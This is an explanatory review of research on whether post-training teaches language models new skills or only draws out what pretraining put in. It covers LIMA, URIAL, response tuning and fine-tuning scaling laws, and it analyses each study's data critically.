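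*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) includes an arithmetic problem that shows how much can depend on one token. The problem asks for the total cost of some pastries, and the last step is to add $204, $160 and $330. Llama-2's chat version correctly wrote $694, but the base model's top choice for the first digit was 8, which would have made the answer $200 too high. Lin and colleagues would count this as a single position, and only a marginal one if 6 was the base model's second or third choice.

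Chen, Perin and colleagues also tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They froze every layer of the base model except the last, which converts the network's internal state into a score for each possible token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version's probabilities. They call whatever this layer can learn superficial, because the layers that relate tokens to one another stay the same.

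| Version of Llama-2-7B | Grade-school maths | TruthfulQA (true and informative) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% |

The new last layer closed nearly all of the gap on TruthfulQA but only about half in maths. It also matched the chat version on tests of toxic and harmful output. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it closed 62% of the gap in maths and 67% on TruthfulQA. Much, but not all, of what Meta's post-training achieved was therefore superficial by this definition.

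The definition is debatable, because training the deeper layers might only make the model more reliable at arithmetic it could already do, in which case the remaining gap would still be elicitation. LIMA's low maths score is a clearer problem for the corollary. A thousand examples were enough to please crowd workers, but the model's maths score was far behind that of the chat version, for which Meta had used about 27,000 instructions and 3 million preference pairs.

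*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) found that post-training can change even fewer tokens and still make a model much better at maths. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change in one version, and more than 98% in the other. These results aren't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' rankings, because the paper measured the difference between the models' probabilities for the tokens likely enough to be sampled.

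The team then swapped tokens between the models during generation. Putting a small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses brought its accuracy down to the base model's level. Adding a small number of the trained model's choices to the base model's responses gradually recovered the improvement. Training can therefore have an important effect even when it changes few tokens. The study still gives the hypothesis some support, because training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

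### Using a prompt in place of training

If a base model only needs a suitable beginning, a prompt could provide it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token prompt that goes before every question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. One is about renewable energy, another asks how a detective could get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers begin warmly, usually list their points by number, and end with a summary or an offer of further help. The third answer is a polite refusal.

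GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. Stronger base models with URIAL did better than their official post-trained versions. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 against 4.44, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 against 4.67. Llama-2-70B still scored 4.62 with only one example in the prompt. Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning might still be necessary for coding, maths and agents.

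Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models in a second 2024 paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's first response and its response to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

| Base model | First response: URIAL | First response: official version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: official version |
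|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the official post-trained versions on the first response only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. With newer models, it trailed by a large margin. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the first-response score rose by 0.1 with URIAL and by 1.6 for the official versions. Either Meta's post-training had improved a great deal, or URIAL's three examples couldn't bring out what the newer base model had learned. The table doesn't show which, but it is evidence against the idea that a fixed prompt can generally replace post-training.

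A simpler explanation for the follow-up scores, at least in part, is that URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the model's official fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

They also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty on tokens the model had already used. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first response, against 7.00 with URIAL. The prompt therefore contributed less than it had seemed to, but the result supports the hypothesis, because the base model could follow instructions fairly well without being shown how.

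Adding examples to the prompt raised the first-response score, which levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the same examples gave almost identical scores up to 50 examples, but its scores kept rising up to 4,000, the whole dataset. Fine-tuning also improved the follow-up responses, although the training data had no follow-up questions. LIMA's finding that performance stays flat as data quantity grows therefore doesn't always hold, even for chat.

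### Following instructions without learning to

Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the questions from URIAL's examples and leaving only the answers barely lowered Mistral-7B's score, from 6.99 to 6.94. Deleting the answers and leaving only the questions lowered it to 5.90, below the 6.52 the model scored with no examples.

Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions removed, which they called response tuning. This taught the model what good responses look like without showing it which instructions they answered. An AI judge that corrects for length then compared it with the same base model trained on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4%.

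The result was almost the same for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. Repeated questions in the responses don't explain the result either, since fewer than 10% of responses began by repeating the question, and removing the repetition made no real difference. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), another study of response tuning, likewise concludes that base models can already process instructions.

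Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that a base model can already match responses to questions but gives all assistant-like responses too little probability to write them. They tested the first part by checking whether a model gave the right response to a question a higher probability than a response to some other question. The base Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%, so by this measure instruction tuning did not improve the matching.

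Even training on good responses turned out to be unnecessary. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on 571 poems, and 23.7% after training only on maths problems. Both models answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The maths-trained model often ended its answers with a row of hash signs and a number, as in its training data. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which won 2.1% of comparisons because it replied to nearly everything with a chess game.

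Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with three rules they had written by hand. The rules raise the probability of ending the response as it gets longer, change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and penalise repetition. At each step, they multiply the base model's probability for a token $w$ after the text $x$ by a probability from the rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

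Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, the rules can make a token more or less likely, but the base model still has to supply the content. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule reduced this to between 10% and 16%.

This is probably the best evidence that answering like an assistant takes very little learning, since the rules contain nothing about how to understand a question. It is weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing else, because the comparison model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about a thousand examples, still won most of the time. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that only one of the three responses they printed was a good answer.

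The rules fit in a short piece of code, whereas LIMA needed 750,000 tokens of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later made this kind of comparison precise by restating the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that can adapt a pretrained model to a task.

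## The case that post-training improves skills, not only format

Zhou et al. and Lin et al. mostly tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on chat, where a judge picks the response it prefers. Critics have instead used tasks with right and wrong answers. They argue that a few hundred examples are enough to make a model sound like an assistant, but that its accuracy at maths and other tasks keeps improving with thousands more.

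### When style and accuracy come apart

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the resulting models were almost as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did the same in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

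The imitators had certainly picked up the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 81% of the time. But their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, got worse:

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT dialogues | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

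ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, which supports the hypothesis. But the last row supports the critics, because training on 6,000 examples of the right kind closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from learning new facts and how much from learning to answer briefly.

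In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems right, and the maths-trained model got 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained model 0.24% of the time.

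On factual questions that take several steps, preference votes agreed with accuracy. GPT-4o preferred the task-trained model by 57% to 20%, and that model was also more accurate (36% against 21%). Still, the maths result means that LIMA's success in preference votes is very weak evidence that a thousand examples are enough for maths.

### Which abilities level off

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, compared how chat, maths and coding abilities improve with more fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on fractions of three datasets, from 1/256 up to the whole. Chat ability, scored by GPT-4 on MT-Bench, appeared somewhere between 336 and 1,344 examples and improved slowly after that. Maths accuracy kept rising up to the full dataset of 110,000 solutions at every model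 size. Coding performance was irregular in the two smaller models and rose steadily only in the largest.

This supports LIMA's result for chat but not for maths. As in the LIMA study, the plateau in chat may partly come from a judge that mostly rewards style.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested more tasks and newer models, from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each base model on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or until the dataset ran out, and fitted accuracy $P$ to a power of the number of examples $D$:

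$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 raises the predicted accuracy from about 36% to 48%. The same coefficients imply very different returns on different tasks:

| Task | Training set | Examples available | Accuracy multiplied by, for ten times more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | GSM8K | 7,500 | 1.35 |
| Multi-step factual questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 1.34 |
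| Following detailed instructions | Conifer | 5,000 | 1.21 |
| Following detailed instructions | Dolly | 15,000 | 1.12 |
| Writing code | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | 1.10 |

The critics' case is strong for maths and multi-step questions but fairly weak for code, where ten times more data would raise a model's score from 40% to only 44%. The two instruction-following rows also support the claim that good examples matter, because Conifer's prompts, unlike Dolly's, contain the kind of constraints the test checks.

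The power law is less certain than the upward trend. Each curve has two adjustable constants and only about four or five points. The formula gives zero accuracy for zero examples, so it can't describe the base model. It also has no upper limit, and for Llama-3-70B on maths it would pass 100% at about 30,000 examples. The multi-step test had only 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by about five points. The maths trend is more secure because it also appeared on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems that Raghavendra and colleagues used to check that Llama-3-8B hadn't seen the test in pretraining. *Skywork-Math* (2024) also found that maths accuracy kept rising with much larger sets of synthetic solutions.

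### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B before fine-tuning, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full training set. Every training solution gave a series of sub-questions and answers, then a marker and the final result. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for format and reasoning errors, and for arithmetic errors in the maths problems. Format errors fell quickly and levelled off at around 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

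They also reported that the total number of mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93 for Llama-3-8B in maths. This adds little, because the correlation rests on four versions of one model, and a wrong answer to a maths problem nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so the two counts would be correlated anyway. They also told GPT-4o that the response was incorrect when asking it to find reasoning errors in maths, which may have encouraged it to find one. The levelling off of format errors is better evidence. If the layout is already right after 100 examples, learning the layout can't explain the improvement from the next 7,400.

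Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separated layout from reasoning more cleanly. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on eight three-line examples, each containing a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26. These could teach the model how to lay out an answer but not how to solve a problem. They then trained it on GSM8K with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model solved 69.3% of test problems in at least one of two attempts, compared with 35.0% after reinforcement learning without the eight examples and 60.7% after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

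Eight similar examples with true sums led to only 60.9%, so luck may explain part of the advantage over full solutions, though almost every other layout-only set also beat full solutions. The experiment supports the critics' distinction, since a handful of examples was enough to teach the layout, while the reasoning took much more training. But it leaves open how much of the ability the model already had, because the model was shown no correct solutions during fine-tuning and had to find them among its own attempts.

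### Learning new facts

The hypothesis also covers knowledge, and the evidence supports it better there. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which factual questions Google's PaLM 2-S base model could answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

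The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Further training made it learn the rest, and its accuracy fell. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a linear formula, where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that are known and unknown facts the model has learned:

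$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Learning unknown facts therefore hurt the model about as much as learning known facts helped it. In the worst case, when the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the fiftieth pass. When the training set was half known and half unknown facts, replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this kind of decline.

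Gekhman and colleagues thought that fine-tuning had taught more than style. Training only on facts that the base model always got right gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts that it got right some of the time gave 43.6%. The format was identical, so the difference probably came from practice at retrieving facts that the model recalled unreliably. Such practice would draw out knowledge from pretraining, which a supporter of the hypothesis could accept, but it isn't a choice of format. The experiment used only one model.

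Later work has examined how training on new facts can lead a model to hallucinate. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the answer in unrelated contexts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta accounted for this risk in Llama 3 by matching its instruction examples to what the model already knew.

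Raghavendra and colleagues wrote up 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, with two questions about each. One question was directly about the event, such as who had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The researchers compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on multi-step questions that didn't involve the new events.

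| How the model got the news | Direct: base | Direct: fine-tuned | Two-step: base | Two-step: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| Event included in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

They concluded that post-training for reasoning helps a model absorb and use new knowledge. The table supports this when the event is in the prompt, where two-step accuracy rises by 44 points for the fine-tuned model and 22 for the base model. The support is much weaker when the models learn the event through fine-tuning, where accuracy rises by 28 points and 25 points respectively. The fine-tuned model mostly kept a lead it had before learning the news. Its accuracy on direct questions is also weak evidence, because those questions were the training prompts.

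When the prompt included the event, some of the advantage from multi-step training came from learning to answer questions at all. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised the base model's accuracy on two-step questions from 34% to 48%, still 23 points behind the model trained on multi-step questions.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a stricter claim than the original. They wrote that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" during pretraining, while Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". A model that learns 100 news stories after pretraining refutes the stricter claim but is only weak evidence against the original.

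### Did training teach the skill or draw it out?

A rising accuracy curve contradicts the idea that a few examples are always enough, but it doesn't show that the model learned a new skill. Raghavendra and colleagues partly concede this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, so testing the model once at that stage may not show whether it already had the skill.

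A better test is to give the base model more attempts at each problem. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, collected GSM8K scores that allow a rough version of this test. The first two columns below show scores for base models with eight worked examples in the prompt. The second column uses the most common answer from repeated attempts. The third shows scores for the same models after fine-tuning on GSM8K's full training set.

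| Model | Base, one answer | Base, majority vote | Fine-tuned, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.0% | 18.1% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.8% | 29.3% | 43.0% |
| LLaMA-33B | 35.6% | 53.1% | 54.6% |

For the 33-billion-parameter model, voting almost matches fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems mostly to have made the model more reliable. For the smallest model, voting closes only 7 points of the 25-point gap. Fine-tuning may have taught it the rest, although correct answers can also appear among the attempts too rarely to win the vote.

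Yuan and colleagues also had fine-tuned models write 100 solutions to each training problem, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on the larger set. LLaMA-7B improved from 35.9% to 41.7% without new problems or a stronger teacher model. With solutions pooled from several LLaMA models, it reached 49.3%. Dong and colleagues' 110,000 solutions came from the same sampling method and covered just 7,500 problems, so much of the rise in their maths curve comes from training on more solutions that LLaMA models had already found to the same problems.

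Li and Liu add that the source of the examples matters more than the training method. Examples from a stronger model can teach the base model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while a model's own filtered answers are more likely to reinforce what it can already do.

Defenders of the hypothesis can also reply that it concerns how little information a model needs to reach a given score, not whether more data would raise the score further. Two later papers give this some support. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example can bring a model to a large share of its maximum performance when it already has the ability.

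### Needing less data and gaining more from it

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from added data. This can sound like the opposite of the claim that larger models need less of it, but both can be true. Their fits for Llama-3 on maths give these figures:

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 1,000 examples | 47% | 69% |
| Points gained by going from 1,000 to 2,000 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
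| Examples needed for 60% accuracy | about 6,000 | about 290 |

The larger model reaches 60% accuracy with about a twentieth of the data the smaller one needs. Its accuracy also rises slightly more with the second thousand examples. On a graph of accuracy against the number of examples, the data saved is the horizontal distance between the two models' curves, and the gain from adding examples is each curve's slope. The transfer law's exchange rate between parameters and data is also a horizontal distance, so it doesn't predict which model will gain more from a bigger dataset.

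Which model gains more from extra data depends on the measure. Doubling the data raises the smaller model's accuracy by 10% of its previous value and the larger model's by 8%, but it removes 9% of the smaller model's remaining errors and 17% of the larger model's. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the larger models' rate of improvement as increasing. That is true only per doubling of the data, since each additional example improves either model's accuracy less than the one before.

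Yuan and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same maths dataset. Each doubling of the data added a roughly constant number of points, and better base models gained fewer, which they suggested was because these models had already learned more of the reasoning in pretraining. Training and test settings may explain part of the disagreement. With the full training set, Llama-2-7B scores about 21% on Raghavendra and colleagues' curve, while Yuan and colleagues measured 41.6%. For Llama-2-13B, the scores are 36% and 50%. Raghavendra and colleagues generated answers with some randomness and a penalty on repetition, which could lower maths scores because solutions have to reuse the same numbers. If this hurt small models most, it would have made the larger models' gains look bigger by comparison.

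The disagreement doesn't affect the claim that larger models need less fine-tuning data. In both studies, the better base models kept scoring higher as data increased, so they needed fewer examples to reach any score the weaker models could also reach. Dong and colleagues mostly found the same, though a smaller model sometimes did better with their smallest datasets.

### Elicitation that goes beyond style

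Lambert took a third position in 2025, in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects. He agrees with Zhou and colleagues that post-training draws out what pretraining put in, but thinks they were wrong to call the result superficial. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out a long chain of reasoning, and the model then does better on a range of reasoning tests. That is a large change in what the model does for its users, even if the underlying abilities came from pretraining.

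Lambert compares post-training to the work Formula 1 teams do on their cars during a season. Teams start with a new chassis and engine, then spend the rest of the year on aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams improve more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on its developers' tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

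He accepts Raghavendra and colleagues' evidence that post-training can teach new skills. But he thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and usually safer to assume that pretraining covered it. He also thinks eliciting a skill is far more efficient than teaching one. His main evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can far outperform supervised fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million examples.

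This involves more training than the number of problems suggests. Misra and colleagues used about 7,500 problems, but their model made 320,000 attempts, eight in each of 40,000 training steps, and learned from the score of each one. Needing few problems is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden ability than needing few examples would be. Lambert's definition of post-training also includes the late stage in which developers continue pretraining on high-quality text. A model can learn new material in that stage, so an improvement from it may not be elicitation.

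The assumption that a skill was probably in the pretraining data also makes the elicitation view hard to refute, because almost any improvement can be attributed to a latent skill. Li and Liu's definition makes the view testable by limiting the number of attempts. On grade-school maths, LLaMA-33B comes close to passing that test with majority voting, but LLaMA-7B doesn't.

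## Whether data needs keep falling with model size on other tasks and in newer models

The 2021 transfer law covers only fine-tuning on Python code, with models of up to about a billion parameters. Today's models are far larger, and few developers fine-tune them just to predict code. Most later experiments on translation, summarisation, maths and business tasks found that larger models need less fine-tuning data, but their results differ on how much less and on whether the reduction levels off.

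At least in small models, transfer from English to German, Spanish and Chinese follows the 2021 pattern, with larger models getting a bigger share of their effective data from pretraining. Pretraining helps most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese, though this order may partly reflect the English tokenizer, which splits Chinese text into many more tokens.

### Translation and summarisation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, pretrained their own models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters. They trained one set on about 280 billion tokens of English and German, and another on about 206 billion tokens of English and Chinese. Models within each set were trained on the same text and differed only in size. They then fine-tuned the models to translate from English into German or Chinese, or to summarise news articles in four languages. They compared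 full fine-tuning with LoRA and with prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a short run of artificial tokens placed before the input.

A multiplicative law fitted the results, with $N$ for parameters and $D_F$ for the number of fine-tuning examples:

$$L(N, D_F) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_m}\,(D_F)^{\beta}} + E$$

$E$ is the loss that neither a larger model nor more data can remove. Here $\beta$ belongs to the data and $\alpha_m$ to model size, the reverse of the 2021 notation. To find how much data a model needs to reach a fixed loss $L^*$, solve for $D_F$:

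$$D_F = \left(\frac{A}{L^* - E}\right)^{1/\beta} N^{-\alpha_m/\beta}$$

The data needed therefore falls as a power of model size, and the ratio $\alpha_m/\beta$ sets how fast. For English–German translation with full fine-tuning, the ratio is 0.52/0.15, or about 3.5, so doubling the model cuts the data needed by a factor of 11. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 million sentence pairs has a predicted loss of 1.01. A 2-billion-parameter model reaches the same loss with about 360,000 pairs, and both amounts are within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their exponents for the other tasks imply these savings:

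| Task | $\alpha_m$, full fine-tuning | $\beta$, full fine-tuning | Data saved by doubling the model, full fine-tuning | Data saved by doubling the model, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11-fold | 22-fold |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5.4-fold | 5,400-fold |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.087 | 6.8-fold | 13-fold |

For comparison, the 2021 coefficients for transfer from text to Python imply a 4.3-fold reduction in the data needed, so the effect is at least as strong on these tasks.

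The 5,400-fold figure isn't believable as a saving. It would mean that a 2-billion-parameter model could learn as much from 19 sentence pairs as a 1-billion-parameter model learns from 100,000. The smallest set in the LoRA experiments had 8,000. The figure is so large because LoRA gained almost nothing from extra data on this task ($\beta$ is 0.025), so matching even a small improvement from model size would take an enormous amount of data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Li, Liu and Xing (2025), also reports small data exponents, between 0.043 and 0.051, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions, maths and code. Dividing by exponents this small makes any estimated saving very sensitive to small errors.

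For English–German, the loss after full fine-tuning correlated only weakly with an automatic score for translation quality across model sizes (−0.18, compared with −0.98 for English–Chinese). The 11-fold reduction in data may therefore give the same loss but worse translations. Zhang and colleagues also chose the learning rate and batch size using the 1-billion-parameter model and kept them for the other models, which may have made the larger ones perform worse than they could have.

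### Whether the saving has a limit

Under the multiplicative law, the data needed keeps shrinking towards zero as models grow. Zhang and colleagues also tried an additive law, which has a very different limit:

$$L(N, D_F) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D_F)^{\beta}} + E$$

Making the model larger shrinks only the first term. Even an infinitely large model would need $\left(B/(L^*-E)\right)^{1/\beta}$ examples to reach the loss $L^*$, so the reduction in data needs levels off as models grow. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to models trained from scratch also has a minimum data requirement.

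The researchers compared the two laws on data that they had kept out of the fits, including all the results for the 16-billion-parameter models. These are the average errors in predicted loss:

| Task | Full fine-tuning: multiplicative | Full fine-tuning: additive | All three methods: multiplicative | All three methods: additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.0052 | 0.012 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
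| English–Chinese translation | 0.0075 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Summarisation | 0.0066 | 0.0072 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The multiplicative law did clearly better at full fine-tuning for translation, but the two laws were almost level on summarisation. Zhang and colleagues adopted the multiplicative law because its errors were slightly lower on average. That is a reasonable basis for predicting loss in this range, but weak support for the claim that the saving in data never levels off, since the fits used only four model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

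Both laws extrapolated poorly to 16 billion parameters in some cases, especially with LoRA and prompt tuning on English–Chinese translation. LoRA's average error there was 0.026 with the multiplicative law. Under that law, ten times more data would lower the 16-billion-parameter model's loss by only about 0.02, so an error of that size could hide a tenfold difference in the data needed. Zhang and colleagues blamed the small number of model sizes and a problem with the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model, whose pretraining had been unstable and gone worse than expected.

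### What more pretraining can't supply

Making a model larger and pretraining it for longer both give a better starting point for fine-tuning, but they may save different amounts of fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, varies the length of pretraining and keeps model size fixed. Barnett fine-tuned 15 checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, each on ten amounts of data from five sources. The fine-tuning sets had only 10 to 1,100 tokens.

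His formula comes from *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer*, a 2021 paper on image models by Mikami and colleagues:

$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $p$ measures pretraining and $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data. As pretraining continues, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero, but the constant $G$, called the transfer gap, stays the same. It sets the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce.

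The paper describes $p$ as a number of steps in some places and a number of tokens in others, but the fitted constants make sense only if $p$ counts steps. For maths papers, $A$ is 318 and $\alpha$ is 0.756, so the pretraining term falls from 4.8 at the first checkpoint (256 steps) to 0.040 at the last (143,000 steps). If $p$ counted tokens, the term would already be below 0.0001 at the first checkpoint. Pretraining would then have had no visible effect, but the measured losses fell clearly.

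Two of the five sources show how much the gap can vary. One was a set of maths papers published after Pythia's training data, and the other was an encyclopedia of invented people in a fantasy world, written by GPT-3.5. With the fitted constants, the last checkpoint gives:

| | Maths papers | Fictional encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining term, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Transfer gap, $G$ | 0.166 | 2.570 |
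| Predicted loss with 100 tokens of fine-tuning data | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Reduction from unlimited further pretraining | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Reduction from ten times more fine-tuning data | 0.020 | 0.37 |

The gap is about four times the pretraining term for maths papers and 52 times for the encyclopedia, so in both cases further pretraining can't remove most of the loss that fine-tuning still could. This matters far more for the encyclopedia, where ten times more fine-tuning data would reduce the loss about 13 times as much as unlimited pretraining. That is roughly what one would expect, since web text doesn't contain facts about invented people. For maths papers, unlimited pretraining would still reduce the loss slightly more than the extra data, because the gap is small and the loss responds weakly to fine-tuning.

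The maths result is less secure. Its 95% confidence interval for the gap is 0.00 to 0.17, so the true gap could be smaller than the pretraining term. For the encyclopedia, the interval is 2.34 to 3.05.

The gap also doesn't reliably measure how far a task is from the pretraining data. Pythia's pretraining data included emails from the company Enron, yet their gap (0.595) is larger than the gap for maths papers that weren't in the data. The genome of a house cat, which barely resembles ordinary text, has a gap of 0.548. Barnett attributes the genome result to the data's high irreducible loss, which leaves the model little structure to learn.

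Barnett had wanted to vary model size too, but couldn't afford enough runs. He speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps. If a larger model halved the encyclopedia's gap and changed nothing else, it could reach the same loss with about 240 times less fine-tuning data, because $\beta$ is only 0.123. His experiment gives no evidence that larger models have smaller gaps. Testing this would require measuring the gap at different model sizes.

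### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

Larger models also seem to make better use of reinforcement learning data. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They rewarded correct final answers and defined test loss as the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong.

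They modelled this loss as a power law in the amount of data, with a slope that depends on model size:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + c(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

In this formula, $k$ measures how quickly a model improves with more data, and it cannot exceed $K_{\max}$. Fitting the formula to base models of up to 32 billion parameters gave a $K_{\max}$ of 0.163 and an $N_0$ of 17 billion. The fitted formula then closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's progress.

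| Parameters | $k$ | Errors removed by doubling the data | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3.2% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7.1% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| Limit of the formula | 0.163 | 10.7% | |

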